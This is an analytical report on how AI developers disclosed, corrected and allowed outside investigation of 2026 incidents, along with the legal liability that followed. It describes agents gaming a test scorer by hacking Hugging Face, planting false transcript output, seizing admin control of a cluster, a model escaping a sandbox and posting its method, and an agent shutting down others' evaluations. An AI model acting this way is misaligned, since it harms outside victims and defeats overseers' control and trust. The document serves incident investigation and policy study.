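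Customers had good reason to care that month. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of research projects involving Astra were on hold in mid-August until they could meet a tougher security standard. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that on 1 September, six days after the technical report, OpenAI said Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also said it would soon release the model broadly, at first limiting the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

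OpenAI has not said when it identified the second model. If it knew by 28 July, it should have added that a different unreleased model, related to one it planned to release, had separately gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. It could have done so without naming Astra or giving a launch date. If it did not yet know, it could have said it was still checking which models had attacked its own network.

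### Anthropic's internal research model

Anthropic also had to describe an unreleased model that summer, the one that scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. On 30 July, Anthropic called it "an internal research test model" and explained in a footnote that it routinely tests such prototypes and did not plan to release this one generally. Readers therefore knew from the start that the model was not the next Claude.

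Anthropic also described the safeguards more clearly than OpenAI did. Its models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that it normally uses to prevent misuse, but they kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes uses in tests. OpenAI's phrase "reduced cyber refusals" could mean that the company had altered the model itself or only the instructions and filters around it.

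The July post was less informative about the model's ability. Anthropic called it "our latest model" and suggested that more advanced models might respond better when they found that a target was real, although it warned that three incidents were too few to be sure. Readers would probably have assumed that the internal model was stronger than Mythos 5, which had kept going. In September, Anthropic described the two as roughly equal in capabilities, so the comparison gave little support to the idea that stronger models behave better.

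"Roughly equal to Mythos 5" is also a better comparison than "comparable in scale". Anthropic has published a system card for Mythos 5, so readers can look up its test results and get a fair idea of what the internal model could do.

The July post gave no indication of who could use the model or whether Anthropic was still running it. The model had no proper name, and by September its description had changed to "an internal, general-purpose research model". Anthropic's August risk report had described an unreleased model called "Model 2". These could be the same model, but the descriptions are too general to tell.

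The footnote's phrase "not planned for general release" also doesn't rule out releasing the model to selected customers, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

The model in Anthropic's fourth incident was easier to describe because it later became a product. Anthropic called it an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so readers could tell which product it was related to and that the released version might behave differently.

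### The Mythos system card

In April 2026, Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not use. The card is dated 7 April and runs to about 245 pages, according to jc-aiwiki, an online wiki. In it, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its most capable model so far, with a "striking leap" in many test scores over Claude Opus 4.6, and said it had decided against general release because of this large increase in ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic's most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) reported that approved partners working on defensive security could use the model through a programme called Project Glasswing.

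The card therefore covered most of the list, including the model's name, who could use it, why Anthropic was holding it back and how it compared with a model on sale. It also reported test results for the model's cyber skills and alignment.

Anthropic also reported misbehaviour in testing. In one test, researchers told an earlier version of the model to escape a secured sandbox and contact a researcher. The model also posted details of its method on public websites, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity* page. In another case, a researcher asked an earlier version to end one evaluation, and it shut down every user's similar evaluations despite specific warnings to be careful.

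The press simplified the sandbox story. The Next Web's full headline gives the escape as the reason Anthropic would not release the model, but the reason in the card was the increase in the model's abilities. In July, Kahn and Forlini wrote that Mythos had gained internet access it was not supposed to have in order to email a researcher, but they did not mention that researchers had told it to get out and make contact. Both accounts gave the escape more prominence than the troubling part, Mythos's posts on public websites, which went beyond those instructions.

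Putting the instruction and the unrequested act in the same sentence makes such mistakes less likely, though it won't prevent all of them. The developer should also state which version of the model was responsible, since the partners in Project Glasswing were not using the earlier version.

A 245-page card would be too much to require for every research prototype. Mythos had users outside the company who needed the information, but a developer may build many experimental models that only a few people run. For those models, an up-to-date page listing the seven facts would be enough, and the developer could publish it if something went wrong.

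### Reporting a discovery without the method

Sometimes a company has to announce what an unreleased model found, even though the model did nothing wrong. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was not a safety incident. The companies test for this ability on purpose, and they did not report that any model had crossed a boundary or accessed an outside system.

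The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government mentioned the discoveries in its own announcement on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

The public still got usable advice. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics, so organisations can protect themselves by switching to them. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Organisations can follow this advice without knowing how the attack works, and publishing the method could help attackers reach systems that have not switched.

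Anthropic had been much more open about similar work in July, when no system in use was at risk. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the model, Mythos Preview, and described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The companies disclosed less in December because publication could do more harm, and developers can apply the same reasoning to incidents.

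The companies also ruled out an obvious misunderstanding by stating that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on another branch of cryptography. A similar sentence on 21 July about the model that posted to GitHub would have made clear to Fortune's readers whether OpenAI was describing one model or two.

The December statement's description of the models would not be detailed enough for a safety incident. The companies called the models only "unreleased" and did not say whether models already on sale could find the same weaknesses. They said they had told the government "promptly", but nobody outside can check that without the dates. The victim of a break-in would need those dates, and should not have to wait for them while a company and a government agree on what to publish.

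### Correcting a description

A developer should correct its description of a model as soon as it learns of an error that could change what somebody does. Such errors include mistakes about whether the model is going on sale, which safeguards were off, or whether any copies are still running. The developer can fix spelling mistakes without comment.

The developer should put a dated correction at the top of the original page. It should quote the wrong words, admit that they were wrong and give the right ones. It should leave the original text in place, so that people can see what it first told them, but mark the faulty sentence. It should also write directly to anyone likely to have relied on the mistake, such as the victim, a regulator or a reporter who repeated it.

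OpenAI did part of this by putting dated updates above its statement of 21 July, where readers would see them first. But in the 28 July update, OpenAI still called IM1 the "pre-release model" while explaining that it was only an internal prototype, and did not acknowledge that "pre-release" had been a mistake. The original phrase remains further down the page with no correction beside it, so anyone who looks up a quotation there could easily come away with the old claim.

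In September, Anthropic corrected its July claim about Claude's beliefs more fully. It restated the claim, explained its basis, and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims". Because the correction appeared in a new post, the July post needs a prominent link to it for people who arrive through a search or an old article. Anthropic also corrected the Mythos system card on 8 and 14 April and dated both corrections, so anyone with an older copy can tell it is out of date.

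Companies can reasonably save minor corrections for a final report, since a string of small ones can look careless, but it is not reasonable to delay a correction about whether a dangerous model is still running. OpenAI published an update about its outside advisers on 29 July, the day it shut down the overlooked checkpoint. It could have added a sentence about the checkpoint, but the public did not hear of it for another four weeks.

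## Letting outsiders check the account

When a developer corrects its own description of a model, readers still have to trust the developer. An outsider can check an unreleased model only by working with the company, usually inside its offices and on its terms. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three researchers do this for six days. Their report is the best outside evidence on how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI decided which dates and questions the report could cover.

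### What an investigator needs

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI named its models, METR published a framework for such inquiries, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A model's "propensities" are what it tends to do, rather than what it can do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish what the model did, under which conditions and safeguards, and how its reasoning changed. METR also wants them to ask whether the model deceived anyone, whether copies of it worked together, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

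METR also wants them to look for the cause. They would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. For this, METR thinks they need four kinds of access:

- They should be able to run every model involved and put it in similar situations, to see whether it misbehaves again.
- They need complete transcripts, or the test environments themselves, so that they can reconstruct events without relying on the developer's selection.
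- They should be able to search the training data with automated classifiers and count how often similar behaviour occurred during training. In a deeper study, the developer would remove part of the data and retrain, to see what changes.
- They need to interview staff, who know how the test was set up and what the records leave out.

Access is of limited use if the developer controls the rest of the investigation. Investigators should also be free to follow the evidence to other dates and models, and to publish conclusions the developer dislikes. The developer can fairly ask them to omit trade secrets and working attack methods, as long as they can tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it mattered.

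METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed to a narrow investigation the next day.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR began work at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR as a contractor. They had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August. They took no payment but used an estimated $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

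METR describes two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

They checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and trying to find the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because many transcripts had small gaps, they had a record of only a little over 90% of it. Outside readers cannot make even this simple check, because OpenAI has not published the transcripts.

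### What the investigation added

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack were IM1 and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. The transcripts also support Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

OpenAI reported in July that its models broke in to steal test solutions, but the investigators revised that motive. Some agents did look for solutions, but the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it. The difference affects the remedy, because agents could still attack other companies for information about the scorer even if a developer kept the answers off the internet.

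ExploitGym made this worse because an estimated 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the permitted route, though its makers didn't intend this. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

The investigators also found that the agents were much more organised than the phrase "cheating on a test" suggests. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then sent hundreds of assignments to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

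Agents also interfered with the evidence by planting false output in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The investigators found only small trials that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler cases. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer that OpenAI was not actually using, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. METR and Redwood wrote in their summary that the most severe cases were similar to one in which an agent submitted a malicious code change under a harmless description.

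At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all 11 that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone. The investigators think an outside process probably killed them, but do not know what it was. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later, so the attack may have lost its coordinators by luck. OpenAI is in the best position to find out what stopped them.

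In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought OpenAI's report of 26 August mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture, while METR's report of the same day was far more revealing. That is a fair comparison of what the reports say about the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's also covers subjects that the investigators had agreed not to cover, such as the company's remedies.

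### The dates and questions OpenAI allowed

OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to the notes in their full report, but virtually all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later. They saw only one from before OpenAI wiped the message board on 6 July, and they had to ask for it. It came from the agent that OpenAI believed was the first to gain administrator control of the package server. The investigators' short summary instead gives the permitted period as 7 to 13 July, and critics have repeated those dates.

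That one transcript shows agents already using a message board on 26 June. The practice had begun in training in May, outside the permitted period. The takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, which continued after 13 July, also fell outside that period. The investigators therefore had good evidence about the attack on Hugging Face but very little about how the behaviour started or how far it went inside OpenAI.

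The agreement listed seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The answer was useful, but it also draws attention to a flaw in a test that OpenAI did not write.

The agreement left out three questions from METR's framework: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. The investigators could not look into whether IM1 had helped to train models that OpenAI sells, for example by generating training data, though a customer would probably want that answer more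 than any of the seven.

METR has since examined part of what the agreement left out. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

The report also relies on OpenAI's statements for some facts, and the investigators mark which ones. OpenAI told them that it had not censored the transcripts. It also said that it had never intended IM1 for production and that nothing critical was missing between 26 June and 6 July, but the investigators had no way to check either claim. They also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so their report is not an endorsement of it.

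### Evidence that came late

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that favours agents already known to have done something wrong. In their second draft, the investigators complained about the gaps. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board.

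The new material substantially changed the report. If the investigators had published after two days, as planned, they would have used less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually reviewed. They could not repeat all their earlier experiments on the larger set, so some passages may still omit relevant events.

No later visit could fully rule out tampering with the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the cluster it ran on. The agents could probably have edited or deleted messages by then. The investigators think extensive tampering is unlikely, but they had no transcripts from that day to check. Companies should copy such records while a test is running, before anyone suspects a problem, and keep the copies where their agents can't reach them. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that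 record agents' behaviour as critical security systems.

### Using the suspect's model to read the evidence

Three people had six days to read 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The investigators caught one analysis agent overlooking a large amount of data and another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. Its write-up of the malicious code change did not make clear that the act was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

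METR found no case of Sol lying, but was not confident it would have noticed one. It also warned that the anecdotes Sol selected might make the agents look better-intentioned or better organised than they were. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the anecdotes, because the investigators could check some of the counts by sampling. But the counts also depend partly on software that Sol wrote or ran.

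A developer could reduce this problem by letting investigators bring another company's model, or an openly downloadable one running on a machine in the developer's offices. Hugging Face analysed the intruder's logs with a model of that kind in July. Different models can miss the same things, but if two unrelated models disagree about a transcript, a person knows to read it. Giving investigators more time would also help. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes, but could not have covered so much material in six days.

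### Locking a model away without losing the evidence

The investigators never ran IM1. OpenAI had cut off access to it on 25 July, four days before the investigators agreed terms, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

A transcript records only what a model did once. In Anthropic's reruns, its internal model usually carried on with the attack that it had originally stopped, which suggests how much a single transcript can miss. Without access to IM1, nobody can tell whether the agents that joined the attack were typical, or whether a clearer instruction would have stopped them.

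OpenAI had good reasons to take IM1 out of use. The model had escaped its test environment, and another experiment might have given it another chance to do so. Every working copy is also one that somebody could steal. And the victim of a break-in would be alarmed to learn that researchers were still running the model.

These aims conflict less than they seem to. Investigators can give a model the transcript up to a certain point and read what it writes next, without carrying out any of the actions it proposes. The test can run on a computer with no internet connection or software tools, so the model can't affect other systems. This would show whether IM1 usually chose to join the attack. Longer tests need simulated replies from the outside world, and their results would be weaker because a model may behave differently if it detects the simulation.

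A developer could immediately stop all ordinary use of the model, keep its files encrypted, and allow supervised sessions for an investigation. It could require two people to approve each session, one of them from outside the company. The company should also need the outsider's agreement before deleting the model. Aviation rules similarly require an airline to preserve the wreckage after an accident.

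### Whether the investigation was independent

Some readers objected to calling the investigation independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and could remove any nonpublic information. It can also decline to invite METR next time. One reader argued that the investigators should have withdrawn when they saw that the board was already in use on the first day they were allowed to examine, because they were not allowed to see the transcripts that could explain its origin.

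OpenAI used its power to remove information, cutting some figures and context about how it had trained and used IM1. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state at the front of the public version that, apart from the removals they mark, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

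Other facts count in the investigators' favour. OpenAI gave them more data because they had criticised the earlier sets, though it could have let the original two days run out. They took no fee, and METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August, so it hardly depended on free use of OpenAI's models to survive.

METR still depends on companies for access. It knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and says this influenced its judgement while drafting and negotiating the text. It also changed some of the tone and emphasis after comments from OpenAI, but it stands by its conclusions.

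The critics are right that OpenAI had too much control, but the investigators still published findings that embarrassed the company. If they had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. The narrow scope did more harm than the redactions, because readers can tell when a figure is missing but not what the investigators would have found if they had been allowed to ask more questions. The work could accurately be described as an independent study of the agents' behaviour, within limits set by OpenAI.

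### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) that it had signed an agreement with METR. The inquiry had already proved useful, because Anthropic found its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR. A company that knows outsiders will read its records has good reason to search them properly first.

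METR's list of updates includes no report on these incidents up to 5 November. That isn't conclusive, because the list also omits the Hugging Face report. METR published other work on Anthropic that autumn, including two pieces written on quite different terms.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR had much more access, and the right to tell readers about redactions, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The table compares these terms with two earlier cases at OpenAI. In November 2025, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

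| Work by METR | The company's power over the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the post | OpenAI had required this approval |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | OpenAI could remove non-public information | All the important removals are marked |
| Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part | Anthropic removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change |
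| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could remove non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic cut nothing in October, although it held a veto. It cut a great deal in November despite having less power, probably because METR had seen more confidential information. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore need to know what the company actually removed, as well as what it was entitled to remove. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which lets readers judge how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

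Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. Before anything goes wrong, companies could agree such terms, including who will investigate, how far back investigators may look and how they can use a locked model. OpenAI reached its agreement nine days after linking its tests to the break-in, when it was already busy with its own inquiry.

Evaluators who already work inside a company could begin even sooner, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testing needs them. Apollo is preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But evaluators inside the company in May might have seen the first message board. They would also have had more to lose by criticising the company, so a company might do better to have a different organisation lead any investigation.

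### Questions from the Senate

In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about the restrictions on investigators and requested answers by 24 September. He also asked about earlier containment failures, the websites agents had used to coordinate, and whether changes to Astra make its behaviour harder to monitor, according to midian182 in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. The question about Astra was a good one, because outside investigators depend heavily on models writing out their reasoning in a form people can follow.

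On 30 September, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The chairman, Josh Hawley, told Liu that Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His written testimony covered the Hugging Face incident, similar patterns across the industry, and ways to anticipate the next case.

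METR could tell the senators about the agents, but it had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how OpenAI had handled the incident. Altman could have answered questions about both. The day before the hearing, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) had urged the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation, and the government can't do that by studying only the models.

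### A federal investigator

Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in specialists such as METR. According to Common Dreams, they say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the July incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, and several attorneys general had shown interest. But Arnold and Llerena say no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and the company's conduct.

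Representative Ro Khanna has also called for a new federal agency, as part of a plan that includes certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies, according to Semafor. An agency that certified models could have a conflict of interest when investigating an incident, because it might have approved the model involved. In aviation, the agency that investigates crashes is separate from the one that regulates airlines.

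One reasonable argument against creating such a body is that the people who know how to do this work are mostly in a few small organisations. A new agency might take years to hire good investigators, or might hire them away from those groups. The methods are also still changing. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes a similar point about safety testing. Because nobody yet knows which tests are sufficient, it supports a bill under which licensed private verifiers would check the most powerful models against a government standard.

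Forcing companies to cooperate might also make them less forthcoming. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to METR at short notice, and the company went back for more data when asked. Employees facing a federal investigator would probably bring lawyers and answer narrowly. A company might keep fewer records if it expected the government to demand them.

An agency holding secrets from every leading developer would also attract thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and later probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near misses and spent more on security. Investigators can limit this danger by leaving the evidence on the developer's premises, as they did at OpenAI.

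The political obstacles are considerable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, and that senators at the hearing disagreed over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. Concern about China is a better argument against a pause than against an investigator, who could examine one incident while the company continued its other work.

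The objections about expertise and candour are stronger, but they are mostly about how to design the body. It could stay small, hire specialists for each case and publish findings without imposing penalties. It would still need legal power, because existing specialists can't force a company to let them in. The *Washington Examiner* piece itself says that groups like METR depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Europe's AI Office has the opposite problem, since it can demand access to models but, according to Brando Benifei, needs more experts.

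Congress could also solve much of the problem without a new agency by requiring any developer whose model breaks into an outside system to preserve the model and its records, and to admit an investigator from an approved list. The developer would pay, but an official would choose the investigator and settle disputes over redactions. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have decided alone that the investigation would begin on 26 June, though it could still have locked IM1 away on 25 July.

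## Liability and repair for those harmed

Outside investigators can establish what a model did to someone's systems, but the systems still have to be repaired and the work paid for. American law requires the developer to do some of this, and the rest is voluntary.

| What the developer may owe | Is it a legal duty in the US? | What happened after the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the activity | In effect, yes: once staff know a model is inside someone else's systems, letting it continue is deliberate | Hugging Face had cut the agents off by 13 July; OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July |
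| Return or delete copied data | Partly: trade secret law restricts the use of stolen code, and a court can order its return | OpenAI was removing the agents' files from an outside storage account by about 20 July |
| Preserve evidence | Yes, once a lawsuit is reasonably likely | OpenAI kept transcripts and locked away IM1's files |
| Help with repair | No, unless a contract or a court requires it | OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem |
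| Pay the victim's costs | Only if the victim wins in court or the developer agrees to pay | No payment is publicly known |
| Prevent a repeat | Not in general, though a court can order it and California can enforce a developer's own safety framework | OpenAI stopped using IM1 and added monitoring |

Deleting the victim's data can conflict with preserving evidence. A developer can keep one encrypted copy for investigators, delete the rest, and tell the victim in writing what it has kept and how long it will keep it.

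A contract can turn some of the voluntary items into duties. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and a company that breaks a contract is generally liable even if it didn't mean to. If their agreement barred unauthorised access, breach of contract might be Hugging Face's simplest claim, although such agreements often cap what either side has to pay. The owner of a web domain that a model attacked by mistake has no contract to rely on.

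### Hacking laws and human intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Two of its clauses on damage apply even if the intruder did not mean to cause any, though the intruder must still have meant to get in.

Schneier asked why nobody has charged OpenAI. The probable reason is that nobody at the company is known to have intended the agents' access to Hugging Face, or to have been aware of it at the time. A prosecutor could point to the agents' written reasoning. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a passage saying that some of it described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". But the court would have to treat that reasoning as OpenAI's own intent. Courts do attribute employees' knowledge to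 their employer, but under the Restatement of the Law of Agency, a summary that American judges often follow, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA. They usually have to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data. Hugging Face's staff time alone would probably cost more than that. But victims also have to prove a violation, which again raises the question of intent. The Act also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software, and OpenAI could argue that this covers a leaky sandbox.

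British law may have a similar gap. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits less easily if the developer was negligent or reckless in designing or containing the system. The firm asks whether recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm should be an offence.

California's equivalent of the CFAA is the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed, wording that fits a company acting through software. The computer's owner can sue without showing a minimum loss and can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything, but must still prove that the defendant acted knowingly.

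### The suit against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, is testing the California law in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to CNBC, cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

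The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused them to be accessed, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the hacking law's term for malicious code. It also relies on a California law, in force since January, that stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST still has to prove that OpenAI had the knowledge the hacking law requires, and the January law leaves OpenAI free to dispute causation and foreseeability.

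LASST answers that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports. Courts generally find wilful blindness only when someone believes a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. LASST also notes in the complaint that OpenAI resumed testing two days after taking the compromised server offline.

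OpenAI could reply that it repaired the server first. The repair looks more like a poor attempt to contain the agents than a decision not to find out where they were going. On the published facts, OpenAI has the stronger argument, because no employee is known to have suspected an attack on Hugging Face before 20 July.

LASST also argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by leaving others to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. According to Lotz, the complaint alludes to an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. A judge could accept the unfairness argument without finding that OpenAI broke the hacking law, because California's Unfair Competition Law, under which LASST brought the case, covers unfair business practices as well as unlawful ones. However, California's courts have not settled on a single test for unfairness.

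#### Whether a group that was not hacked can sue

Under California's hacking law, only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue. Others can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident, and that it has given three such briefings.

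California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in 2023, when the California Medical Association sued the insurer Aetna. The time counts only if the organisation spent it on a mission it already had and not on the lawsuit. LASST fits this rule fairly well, but OpenAI may argue that briefing people about the dangers of AI is LASST's ordinary work, so the incident caused it no loss.

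If California's Attorney General brought the case, the state would not have to show a loss of its own. Florida's Attorney General is already in court on other grounds, in a lawsuit that began in June. On 28 September, he asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting, and he attributed this inaction to "structural reasons". Hugging Face does business with AI developers, so it may have more to lose than to gain by suing one. It can still sue until July 2028 under the CFAA and July 2029 under California's law, which set deadlines of two and three years, respectively, from the intrusion or its discovery.

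#### The order LASST wants

LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents that it develops or uses. LASST is not asking for damages. Whitmer hopes such an order would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

The word "knowingly" could weaken the order considerably. If agents again attacked someone without staff noticing, the company might argue it had not violated the order. An order requiring live monitoring of every hacking test would be easier to enforce.

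OpenAI called the break-in "a serious incident" but said that the lawsuit was "completely without merit". No ruling was publicly known by early December.

### Negligence and the earlier warnings

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the developer owed it reasonable care and failed to provide it, and that this failure caused a kind of loss the law compensates. The victim does not have to show that anyone at the developer knew about the intrusion. LASST did not base its suit on negligence, but Hugging Face or another victim could.

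Liability depends heavily on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. The victim has to show only that OpenAI could have predicted harm of this general kind, not an attack on Hugging Face in particular. The warnings of May and June make this much easier to show. An agent that reaches the internet without permission might only browse, but agents that scan a network and take over a server have attacked systems outside their task. OpenAI had evidence of both kinds of behavior by 5 July, and then restarted tests that asked agents to write working attacks.

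The argument that different teams had seen different warnings would be a weak defence for OpenAI, because courts judge negligence by what a reasonable company would have known, and a reasonable company passes such warnings between teams. A plaintiff would also quote OpenAI's later admission that the early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response.

Anthropic is in a somewhat better position on foreseeability because it is not known to have had similar warnings before its first break-in in January. A plaintiff could still argue that running hacking tests with an open internet connection was careless in itself. Since OpenAI's statement of 21 July, no developer can easily claim that such an attack was unforeseeable, so one company's disclosure raises the standard of care for the whole industry.

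The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle than foreseeability. California courts generally refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or property damage, unless the two sides had a special relationship. The main cost of an intrusion is often staff time. Hugging Face could argue that altered systems are damaged property, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree. The hacking statutes cover the cost of responding to an intrusion, but they require knowledge or intent. A victim that can prove only negligence may therefore be unable to recover that cost.

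### The Senate debate

Senator Hawley proposed a much simpler rule at the Senate subcommittee hearing of 30 September. Liu quoted him as saying, "If you break it, you pay for it." Taken literally, this is strict liability, under which a developer pays for damage no matter how careful it was. The legislation Hawley had announced the day before was narrower and, according to Roll Call, would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

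Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law offers some recourse. Victims could bring negligence or product liability claims under state law, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. Ohm praised the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations but expected "a lot of confusing case law" without new legislation. He also warned that criminal laws written for human offenders often require proof of intent.

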